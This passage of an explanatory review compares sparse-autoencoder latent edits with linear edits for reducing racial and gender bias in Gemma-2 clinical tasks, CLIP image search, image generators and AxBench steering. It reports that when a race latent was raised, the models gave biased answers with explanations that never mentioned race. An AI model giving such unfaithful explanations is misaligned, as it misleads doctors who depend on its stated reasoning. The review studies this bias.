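A latent's apparent meaning also depends on the texts used to interpret it. Neuronpedia, a public website that describes SAE latents, labels one latent in the 2B model as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In discharge summaries, the same latent fires on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions from clinical passages, and later used those descriptions to choose which latents to delete.

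### Raising the latent and reading the explanations

To test whether the Black latent affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace raised it while the model processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. If $r$ is the Black latent, the edit is

$$f_r'=f_r+\alpha\,\max_i f_i,\qquad x'=\sum_i f_i'\,v_i+b$$

where the other strengths stay the same. The model had to state the patient's race, answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain its answer.

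| Latent raised | Model | Outputs that state the intended race | Change in "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2B | 100% | +51 points |
| Black | 9B | 78% | +80 points |
| White | 2B | 80% | −1 point |
| White | 9B | 100% | +9 points |

In one example, the unedited 2B model wrote that the note did not mention race and answered "No". With the latent raised, it wrote "African American", answered "Yes", and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. A doctor who relied on the explanations would not learn that race had affected the answer. Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring decisions.

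Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength $\alpha$ on 100 other summaries, by dividing the share of "Yes" answers by the perplexity of the output. This rule favours strengths that produce many "Yes" answers, so the increases of 51 and 80 points don't measure how biased the models are in ordinary use.

The latent fires on gunshot wounds and prison as well as on racial terms, so raising it might suggest violence directly and not only through race. Writing "African-American" into the notes would help separate these explanations. Ahsan and Wallace do this in their later tasks but report no such test for belligerence.

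The comparison with White patients is imperfect too, because the middle-layer latents for "white" also fired on phrases like "white blood cell" and the researchers had to use latents from later layers.

### Invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace first tried deletion on a simple task, asking the models to invent a short description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They picked three conditions on which the Black latent fires strongly and generated 500 descriptions for each. As a baseline, they added an instruction to avoid demographics that solely reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

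| Model | Condition | No change | Latent deleted | Instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Uterine fibroids | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| 2B | History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| 2B | Gestational hypertension | 85% | 52% | 71% |

Deleting one latent lowered the share by 34 points on average, while the instruction lowered it by 18. With 500 descriptions per condition, the differences between the two methods are too large to be sampling noise.

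It is harder to say how much of the bias the deletion removed, because Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better and set no target, even though fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black women.

Deleting the latent also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error. That error may be unusually large here, because Google trained these SAEs on the base models and the experiment used the instruction-tuned ones. The paper reports no run with the reconstruction alone, and it doesn't specify whether the "before" descriptions also passed through the SAE. Discarding the error could therefore account for some of the 34 points.

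Other edits can also change the patients a model invents. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that three open models store gender mostly in their MLP layers. By replacing activations there, they could reliably change the gender information, and with it the patient descriptions for specific conditions.

### Evidence for a diagnosis and pain management

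The more realistic tasks start from a patient's record. In one, the model reads a summary of a hospital stay, is asked whether the patient is at risk of a condition, and answers "Yes" or "No". Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each summary by inserting "African-American" or "white" before the patient's sex. They excluded summaries that already discussed the condition so that the task wouldn't be trivial. The summaries averaged about 390 to 770 tokens.

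The other task uses Q-Pain, a set of short cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. The model decides whether to offer it. The Black and White versions differ in the patient's stated race and first name.

The researchers measured bias with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each version of a case, they subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". The racial gap is

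$$\Delta=(\text{Yes}-\text{No})_{\text{Black}}-(\text{Yes}-\text{No})_{\text{White}}$$

A gap of 0.15 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $e^{0.15}\approx1.16$ for the Black version. If the White version had a 50% chance of "Yes", the Black version would have 54%. With the largest gap, 0.51, the Black version would have 62%.

This time they read the clinical descriptions and deleted every latent related to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B. This selection resembles the human step in SHIFT.

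| Task | Model | Cases | Racial gap before | Change in gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | none |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | −0.05 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | none |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | none |

Deletion reduced the gap by a sixth for gestational hypertension and a tenth for fibroids, but did not reduce it in the other tasks. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better on these records, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, however, the instruction overcorrected, making "Yes" much more likely for White patients. Deletion had worked better than the instruction on invented patients.

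Ahsan and Wallace also report how much deletion changed the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits for a given text:

$$\text{FLDD}=1-\frac{(\text{Yes}-\text{No})_{\text{after}}}{(\text{Yes}-\text{No})_{\text{before}}}$$

This fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) ranged from 0.01% to 2.9%. FLDD doesn't measure bias, so it can be low even when deletion greatly reduces bias. If the logit difference were 3.15 for the Black version and 3.00 for the White one, lowering the first to 3.00 would remove the whole gap, with an FLDD of only 4.8%. The change in the gap itself is better evidence that deletion did little.

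### Why deletion did so little

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that simple tasks may use a fairly localised representation of race, while in realistic tasks race may be more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. They don't test this directly.

As a check, the researchers deleted race latents in five consecutive layers instead of one. FLDD hardly changed, going from 2.9% to 3.0% for fibroids and from 1.1% to 1.0% for gestational hypertension. So the failure is probably not due to later layers restoring the same few latents. However, the paper lists its race latents only for the middle layer, so it is unclear how the researchers chose the latents in the other four layers.

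Everything the later layers compute depends on the middle layer's residual stream. So if the researchers deleted the latent at every token and a gap remained, the edited activations must still have differed between the two versions of a note. That difference must lie in the remaining latents or, if the researchers kept it, in the SAE's reconstruction error.

All the deleted latents had descriptions that mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or language, and their estimated effects on the answers were small, at most about 0.07. Race could have affected the answers through latents with purely clinical descriptions, which selecting latents by these descriptions would miss. The attribution rule that Shan and Mueller tested ranks latents by their effect on the answer, so it could include those latents.

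Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, provide indirect support for dispersal. They trained linear probes on sentences from MIMIC-III notes that either stated the patient's race or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. The probes for explicit statements pointed to words such as "African" and "Asian", while those for hints pointed to countries such as Haiti and Russia. Different neurons aligned with each kind of probe. But a concept spread over many neurons can still be a single SAE latent, and the study covered Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, not Gemma.

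The Black latent's low AUROC does not explain the results on the diagnosis tasks well. It shows that the latent often fails to detect race when a note doesn't state it, but every note in these tasks contained "African-American" or "white", and the latent fires on "African-American". The low AUROC better explains the Q-Pain results, because first names also signal race there and the latent may not fire on them. Ahsan and Wallace did not test names and stated race separately.

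If the edit adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, any race information in that error survives. The paper describes reconstructing the activations for the invented patients, but doesn't state explicitly whether the clinical tasks used reconstructions too. An FLDD of 0.01% suggests that the researchers kept the error or used reconstructions in both runs, since discarding it in only one run would probably have changed the answers more. Comparing deletion with and without the error would show how much of the remaining gap depends on the error, but Ahsan and Wallace don't report that comparison.

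A simpler explanation for the contrast is that the tasks differ. When a model generates a fictional patient, it has to write a racial term, and the Black latent makes one such term more likely. When it processes a patient record, race is one word among hundreds and has to influence a "Yes" or "No" answer about something else. Deleting a latent that promotes the word "Black" could work well on the first task and poorly on the second, even if race information were no more dispersed in the second.

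### Doubts about the racial gaps

Some of the gaps may not be racial bias. The most debatable is also the largest in the table, the gap for fibroids, which are more common among Black women. The prompt asks whether the patient is "at risk", and a doctor asked about risk might reasonably consider how common a condition is. Ahsan and Wallace argue that the model should look only for evidence in the patient's own history. They called the task "risk prediction" in the first version of their paper and "diagnosis evidence" in the 2026 revision.

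Changing any words in a prompt can also shift a model's answer, so *Compared to What?* (2026) compared the effect of changing race in Q-Pain prompts with that of paraphrases that altered a similar number of tokens. GPT-2 Large's apparent racial bias was no longer evident in this comparison, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B showed no effect of race. The test used only 50 cases, so it could have missed small gaps, though the same method easily detected gender bias in *Bias in Bios*.

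Ahsan and Wallace tested whether their gaps differed from zero, but didn't compare them with the effect of a paraphrase. All five gaps were statistically significant, but a consistent response to the wording would be too. On Q-Pain, the 2B model favoured Black patients and the 9B model favoured White patients, which also makes a racial bias shared by both models less likely. If part of a gap comes from wording, deleting race latents can't be expected to remove that part.

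*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses a related safeguard, comparing each gap with the variation between repeated samples of the same prompt. It also tests stated race and names separately, predicting that only names would lower the models' pain ratings.

### A linear direction on the same tasks

The only baseline in the clinical study is prompting. Ahsan and Wallace cite the linear edits of Karvonen and Marks and of Nguyen and Tan, but don't test either on these tasks. Affine concept editing reduced race gaps in interview rates to below one point in its main test. That result doesn't show that editing a direction would work better than editing latents on the clinical tasks, because the models and tasks differ and the edit covered every layer.

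The clinical data would suit a direct comparison between deleting the latent and a linear edit. Each note exists in two versions that differ only in the stated race, so one could average the activations for each version, subtract one average from the other to get a direction, and move the activations of new notes to the midpoint along it. For a fair comparison, both edits should cover the same layers. The direction might capture little more than the difference between the words "African-American" and "white", so the test should include notes in which only the name suggests race.

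*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) applies related edits to clinical text, as two linear baselines for reducing the influence of spurious features on classification. One adds a mean difference between paired prompts at a single layer, and the other adds a debiasing vector only when a linear probe detects bias. The paper uses models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, so its results can't be compared with the Gemma-2 results.

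Ahsan and Wallace also give a reason not to erase race fully. Some clinical features associated with race are relevant to treatment, and forcing a model to give equal rates of "Yes" to all groups could make it ignore them. This is an argument for using an edit only on tasks where race should play no part, whether the edit deletes latents or a direction.

### Finding a bias and removing it

The Black latent was useful for generating hypotheses about where the models are biased. It fired on cocaine use, gestational hypertension and fibroids, and when the models then invented patients with these conditions, at least 85% were Black. Nobody had to list the conditions in advance, though finding the latent required race labels. We can't tell how well the latent predicts bias without results for conditions on which it doesn't fire.

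Changing the stated race was enough to detect the gaps in the realistic tasks, without an SAE. The latent was useful for choosing which conditions to test. A linear direction might also do this if one ranked the words in the notes by their component along it and read the top of the list, but Ahsan and Wallace did not try this.

They cite a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues whose title recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. The clinical results fit that advice. A single latent can reveal that a model links Black identity with cocaine, but removing the bias requires intervening on every latent through which race affects the answer.

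Some of those latents may also represent facts that the model needs. Deleting a latent for cocaine might weaken a racial association, but it would also remove evidence relevant to a question about cocaine abuse. Anyone choosing which latents to delete would have to decide whether each clinical latent stands in for race, and Ahsan and Wallace point out that this defeats the purpose of using an interpretable method.

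## Debiasing image-text embeddings with sparse latents

The strongest published claims that sparse dictionaries beat direct edits concern models that handle images as well as text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for captions, trained to give a photo and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. To search a photo collection, one embeds a query such as "a photo of a criminal" and ranks the photos by their cosine similarity to it. Each photo or query has a single embedding, with 512 numbers in the smaller versions of CLIP.

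Bias appears in who is in the search results. Researchers usually compare the mix of genders or races in the top 500 photos with that in the whole collection. One measure is KL divergence, as in Shan and Mueller's study. Another, MaxSkew, looks at the most over-represented group. If $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the collection and $\hat p_g$ its share of the results, then

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\ \ln\frac{\hat p_g}{p_g}$$

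In a collection that is half women, a MaxSkew of 0.334 means that one gender fills 70% of the results.

A search that returned random photos would score almost perfectly on both measures, so they mean little without a check that the search still works. CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photos, allows this check because it has labels for hair colour, whereas FairFace, which has over 100,000 faces, has labels only for race, gender and age.

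### Select-and-Project

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on CLIP's image embeddings. Before the SAE sets weak latents to zero, latent $i$ has a raw score $e_i\cdot x$ plus a constant, where $e_i$ is a vector of encoder weights. Their method, Select-and-Project, uses these raw scores:

1. Rank the latents by how much their raw scores differ between photos of men and photos of women, and keep the top 16.
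2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from the 16 scores. Call its weights $a_i$.
3. Combine the encoder weights into one direction, $v=\sum_i a_i e_i$.
4. Project $v$ out of every image embedding.

The ranking rule, called Stylist, compares the whole distribution of a latent's scores in the two groups, not just the average.

Before the sigmoid, the logistic regression outputs $\sum_i a_i(e_i\cdot x)+c=v\cdot x+c$. So $v$ is the weight vector of a linear gender probe on the embedding, restricted to combinations of 16 encoder directions. The last step applies the same projection to every photo, whichever latents fire. Select-and-Project is therefore a linear edit, equivalent to one round of INLP with a restricted probe. The dictionary only limits which directions the probe can use, and the SAE isn't needed once $v$ is found.

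Bărbălau and colleagues combine the directions because a latent for men seems to represent "human and male", and one for women "human and female". Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first representing human traits and the second gender, so that the two latents have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Projecting out both directions would remove the human traits along with gender, but their difference, (0, 2), involves only gender.

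The table gives results for gender on CelebA. The last column is for recognising hair colour in the worst-off group, where 0.5 is chance.

| Edit to the image embeddings | KL | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |
| Projecting out all 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Deleting latents chosen by Stylist | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
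| Deleting latents chosen by a linear probe | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Deleting latents chosen by similarity to captions | 0.101 | 0.237 | 0.748 |
| Projecting out an unrestricted probe direction | 0.146 | 0.288 | 0.754 |

Select-and-Project cut KL by 30% and hardly affected hair-colour recognition. The paper's claim of a 3.2-fold improvement over ordinary latent deletion is based on KL values of 0.079 for Select-and-Project and 0.260 for deletion, but 0.260 is more than twice the unedited model's KL. Deleting Stylist's latents gave a lower KL than Select-and-Project, but hair-colour recognition fell almost to chance. Deleting the latents that best tracked captions like "a photo of a male" kept hair-colour recognition nearly intact and gave a lower MaxSkew than Select-and-Project, but a higher KL.

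On FairFace, Select-and-Project does slightly better than latent deletion, with a KL of 0.048 compared with 0.057. The paper reports the same 0.048 for projecting out all 16 directions, so the result seems to come from that version, which did heavy damage to hair colour on CelebA. FairFace has no labels that would reveal such damage.

Bărbălau and colleagues tested only gender. Their method of combining directions works for two groups, so it would need changes to handle race.

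### The dense directions they did not test

The unrestricted probe in the last row of the table is the only dense baseline that used the same labels to edit the same embeddings, and it made the bias worse. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that restricting the probe to 16 latents keeps it from fitting accidental correlations in the training photos. That may be right, but a single probe direction is also a poor choice for this task.

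Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean embeddings of men and women. For a query $q$, the gap between their average scores is $q\cdot\delta$. After projecting out $v$, it becomes

$$q\cdot\delta-\frac{(q\cdot v)(v\cdot\delta)}{v\cdot v}$$

which can be larger than before. In the earlier example with two numbers, one round of INLP moved the group means from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). A query pointing along (0, 1) scored both groups equally before the edit and favours one of them afterwards.

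Projecting out $\delta$ itself makes the gap zero for every query and requires only two averages of the labelled photos. It would not guarantee balanced results, because the top 500 photos also depend on each group's spread and because CLIP's similarity measure rescales the embeddings. Bărbălau and colleagues did not test this projection, LEACE, or multi-round INLP.

The other baselines edit the query instead of the photos, and use different information. Orth-Proj makes the query orthogonal to the embeddings of captions that mention a gender, and needs no labelled photos. It did slightly better than Select-and-Project on CelebA, with a KL of 0.071, but on FairFace it raised KL from 0.130 to 0.340.

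BendVLM did far better than Select-and-Project, with a KL of 0.019 on CelebA and 0.010 on FairFace. It takes labelled photos relevant to the query and adjusts the query until it is equally far from the photos of men and the photos of women. If all the vectors have length one and the squared distances are averaged within each gender, that condition is $q\cdot\delta=0$ for those photos. BendVLM, the best single method in the comparison, is therefore close to a difference-in-means edit fitted separately to each query.

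The paper claims to improve on the state of the art by a factor of 1.8. This figure comes from CelebA, where combining Select-and-Project with BendVLM lowered KL from 0.019 to 0.010. On FairFace, the combination lowered KL from 0.010 to 0.008, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

INLP does work on CLIP if it removes enough directions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, used it on image embeddings from FairFace, then replaced the deleted components with a neutral average, much as ACE does. A gender probe's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.9% with one direction removed, 67.7% with five and 59.3% with ten. For race, where chance is about 14%, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 27.5% with five directions removed and 19.1% with ten.

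Removing five directions reduced gender skew in searches of everyday photos from 0.172 to 0.070 on one CLIP model, though both figures varied a lot between runs. The right photo came first for 59.7% of queries, up from 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias occupies several dimensions. For gender, R-LACE needed to delete only one dimension of BERT's embeddings. Removing race can require deleting up to six, because there are seven group means to equalise. The paper provides a strong linear baseline but includes no SAE method to compare with it.

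### Sparse Embedding Modulation

In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) edit the query without needing labelled photos. They trained their SAE, which has 16,384 latents, on 8.5 million captions.

They chose latents over dense embeddings after a test with captions such as "a photo of a female doctor", in which every profession appeared equally often with each gender. They trained a probe to predict the profession, then tried to predict gender from that probe's outputs. The gender predictions were correct 92.3% of the time with CLIP's embeddings and 80.0% with the SAE's latents. For race, the figures were 95.7% and 75.5%. The latents seem to separate the concepts better, but the probe on the latents had 32 times as many inputs, which may make it easier to find weights unrelated to gender.

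Sparse Embedding Modulation (SEM) rescales latents instead of deleting them. A language model writes 20 captions for each group, for example "A portrait of a man", and 328 neutral captions about subjects such as puppies and canyons. SEM then gives each latent two scores between 0 and 1.

The relevance of latent $j$, $R_j$, is the share of neutral captions on which the latent is weaker than on the query. To compute the bias score, $B_j$, the method takes the latent's median strength on each group's captions. It then finds the share of neutral captions and the share of the other groups' captions on which the latent is weaker than that median, and keeps the smaller share. $B_j$ is the largest of these values across groups. A latent for "person" gets a low bias score because it fires about equally for men and women.

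If $h_j$ is the latent's strength on the query and $m_j$ its median on the neutral captions, the new strength is

$$h_j'=M_j h_j+(1-M_j)\,m_j,\qquad M_j=(1+R_j-B_j)^2$$

A latent with a relevance of 0.2 and a bias score of 1 has $M_j=0.04$, so it moves almost all the way to its neutral level. With a relevance of 0.9 and a bias score of 0.1, $M_j$ is 3.24, which amplifies the latent. The SAE then decodes the new strengths into an embedding. Because $M_j$ depends on the query, this edit is not linear.

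The formula removes less bias from stereotyped queries, because a stereotype also raises a latent's relevance score. Suppose the query "a photo of a nurse" activates a latent for women more strongly than 90% of the neutral captions do. Even if that latent has the highest possible bias score, $M_j$ is 0.81, so the latent keeps most of its strength. When Guimard and colleagues dropped the relevance term, KL for stereotyped queries on CelebA fell from 0.240 to 0.110, compared with 0.314 for unedited CLIP. But precision in searches for hair colour also fell, from 73% to 64%, so the term protects useful content.

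The table shows KL on FairFace for stereotyped queries, where lower is better. Fair comparisons are between methods that had the same information.

| Edit to the query | Information used | Race, smaller CLIP | Gender, smaller CLIP | Race, larger CLIP | Gender, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.244 | 0.114 |
| Orth-Proj | Captions about groups | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.213 | 0.034 |
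| SEM | Captions about groups | 0.231 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.097 |
| PRISM | The same, plus captions for the query | 0.152 | 0.085 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| SEM | The same, plus captions for the query | 0.217 | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.109 |
| BendVLM | The same, plus labelled photos | 0.098 | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.005 |
| BendVLM with SEM | The same, plus labelled photos | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.007 |

SEM beat Orth-Proj in three of the four columns, but Orth-Proj had the lower KL on both models for CelebA's stereotyped queries. PRISM, which learns a linear projection, beat SEM in all four columns, but it must be retrained for each task and each kind of bias. On UTKFace, another face dataset, SEM with group captions slightly increased racial skew on both models. SEM did best on race when combined with BendVLM, where it lowered KL by about 40%.

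SEM looks stronger on classification. Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to classify whether people in CelebA photos were blond and measured accuracy for the worst-off group. With the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, SEM raised this accuracy from 50.2% to 75.0%, compared with 68.8% for PRISM and 48.6% for Orth-Proj. With the ResNet-50 version, SEM raised it only from 76.8% to 79.8%, slightly below the 80.1% reached by a calibrated version of Orth-Proj.

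Orth-Proj represents linear erasure poorly because it deletes the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", including what they have in common. Select-and-Project avoids this by subtracting one from the other. One could do the same without an SAE by averaging the embeddings of the 20 captions about men and of the 20 about women, then projecting out the difference. LEACE could also use those captions as labelled data. Guimard and colleagues did not test either of these methods or INLP.

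They also report that SEM preserves meaning much better than Orth-Proj. After Orth-Proj, embeddings for captions like "a photo of a female doctor" had an average similarity of 0.415 to the original embedding of the same caption without the gender, compared with 0.878 after SEM. In that test, though, SEM computed its relevance scores from the caption without the gender, which Orth-Proj did not use.

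### How much comes from the reconstruction alone

SEM discards the SAE's reconstruction error, so some of its effect may not depend on which latents it rescales. Guimard and colleagues ran a control on a version of SEM that uses no captions about groups. This version finds each latent's median strength across ten paraphrases of the query, then weakens the latents with low relevance. In the control, they decoded the medians without weakening any latents.

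On FairFace with the smaller CLIP, the full version lowered KL for race from 0.237 to 0.170 and for gender from 0.139 to 0.088. The control lowered them further, to 0.139 and 0.078. Taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary CLIP embeddings, without an SAE, gave 0.143 for race and 0.131 for gender. The whole gain for race therefore comes from paraphrasing. The SAE seems to help with gender on this model, but on the larger CLIP the median without an SAE did better than either SAE version.

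Rescaling was more useful for classification. On the larger CLIP, worst-group accuracy for blond hair was 74.5% with rescaling and 64.0% without it. The paper does not report this comparison for the versions that use captions about groups.

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran another control, on image embeddings. They trained SAEs on FairFace, deleted the latent that fired most strongly for each group, and compared this with deleting random latents. Their skew figures are MaxSkew for the top 1,000 photos, multiplied by 100.

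Gender skew was 18.8 with no edit. When the reconstruction replaced the original embedding, skew was 10.5 after deleting gender latents and 10.6 after deleting random ones, so nearly all the improvement came from the reconstruction. The choice of latents mattered for race, where skew was 43.5 after deleting race latents and 57.6 after deleting random ones.

An SAE trained on faces reconstructs other images poorly, and using its reconstructions cut accuracy on ten easy object classes from 99.5% to 59.1%. An and colleagues therefore mix 60% reconstruction with 40% original embedding, which keeps accuracy at 97.5% but leaves a gender skew of about 14. The supplement to *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* reports that a classifier could still identify gender from the full reconstruction 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% before. Reducing skew in search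 results evidently doesn't require removing much gender information.

### From one embedding to every token

CLIP's final embedding is used directly to compute a similarity score. Once an edit projects a direction out of every photo's embedding, that direction can't affect the photos' dot products with any query. In a language model, later layers may still recover gender, for example through attention to unedited tokens, so the same kind of edit that balances search results might have little effect on the model's answers.

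Setting a component to zero is also safer in CLIP, which has no layers after the edit, than in Gemma-3, where the edit disrupted later layers. Replacing activations with reconstructions carries a similar risk in a language model, which would have to process an imperfect reconstruction at every token, while CLIP uses only one per photo or query.

Someone editing a language model must also decide which tokens to edit. *debiaSAE* (2024) steers PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about images, using latents chosen because their descriptions mention fairness or gender equity. Its options include adding a latent's direction to all tokens, only to tokens where the latent fires strongly enough, or to all tokens if the latent fires strongly enough on at least one. SEM would need further changes because it scores latents by comparing whole captions, and it isn't obvious what the neutral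 comparison for a single token should be.

Stable Diffusion uses the vectors that a CLIP text encoder computes for each token of the prompt, so image generators offer some evidence on the choice of token. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used biographies from *Bias in Bios* to average each latent's strength over the men and over the women in each profession. They decoded the difference into a vector and subtracted a small multiple of it from the job word's vector.

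An SAE's decoder is linear, so this vector is exactly the difference between the two groups' mean reconstructions. It differs from an ordinary difference-in-means direction only because of reconstruction error. Wu and colleagues did not test the ordinary direction, so their results can't show that the SAE adds anything.

The effects were small. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images showing a profession's more common gender fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, or about 14 images out of 830. In the larger SDXL, it fell from 94.0% to 88.0%, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. The choice of token mattered about as much as the edit. When Wu and colleagues used the end-of-text token instead of the job word to choose the direction, the share in Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose to 86.1%, above the unedited model's 83.3%.

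An and colleagues also edited the image vectors that InternVL2 passes to its language model. They tested it on questions about gender and age that the image doesn't settle, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. With latents chosen on synthetic faces, deleting gender latents raised accuracy on the age questions from 43.1% to 47.2%, while deleting age latents raised it only to 44.8%. With latents chosen on FairFace, either deletion raised it to 47.5%. In image search, by contrast, deleting age latents reduced age skew far more than deleting gender latents did.

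## Dictionaries against linear baselines on concepts other than demographics

Few of the gender and race experiments compare latents with a well-fitted linear direction on the same task. Researchers have made such comparisons on a much larger scale for other concepts, such as baseball, living rooms or the language of a document. People who claim that simple linear methods match or beat SAEs usually cite these results. But most of the comparisons test recognising a concept or making a model write about it, which are quite different tasks from making a model stop using it.

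### Detecting a concept in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that include it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. The supervised methods learned a direction for the concept from these 144 examples. In the detection test, each method scores new passages for whether they contain the concept. Some passages are meant to mislead by using a related word in a different sense, such as a text about savings banks when the concept is a river bank.

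The table gives averages over the four layers. The last two columns belong to the steering test.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) | Steering win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
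| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it at the same time.

The SAE's poor score of 0.695 is mostly due to the choice of latent. Using the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept raised the score to 0.917, which is 0.025 below the score for difference in means. Someone removing gender would normally have labels too, so the smaller gap is the relevant one.

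A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so most of these concepts can be recognised from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. The test has the same weakness as the one on biographies of nurses and professors, where deleting "she" and "he" worked about as well as SHIFT.

### Steering towards a concept

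In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while an edit pushes it to mention the concept. The edit adds a fixed vector to the activation at every token:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,w$$

For the SAE, $w$ is the latent's direction $v_i$. A language model then grades the response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a single 0 makes it 0. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give $3/(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=1.5$. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

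Prompting was by far the best steering method, and the difference in means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE. Whether a linear method steers better than the SAE therefore depends on which direction it adds.

The worked example for LEACE suggests why the probe does badly. The groups there differed only in the first number, but the best probe's weights were (2, −1). Adding (2, −1) to an activation also changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

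### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the SAE did badly in AxBench because many of its latents were the wrong kind for steering. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly make the model more likely to produce certain words. A description based on the texts that activate a latent is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

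To tell the two kinds apart, they multiply a latent's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. To get the output score, they turn the latent up strongly after a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and look at the best-placed of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in

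$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair in a later layer has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Turning it up by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In a sample of 100 latents from every layer, hardly any scored high on both.

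Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out latents with low output scores. The rows for the other methods show Wu and colleagues' original results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
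| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, the SAE's score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 when they repeated the test, and the strictest filter added only 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the first increase. They did not repeat the test for the difference in means, whose score might have risen as much.

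When the filter drops a latent with a low output score, it also drops that latent's concept from the average, while the averages for the other methods still cover all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards, the other methods would do better on them too. A fair comparison would use the same concepts for every method, but the paper doesn't report one.

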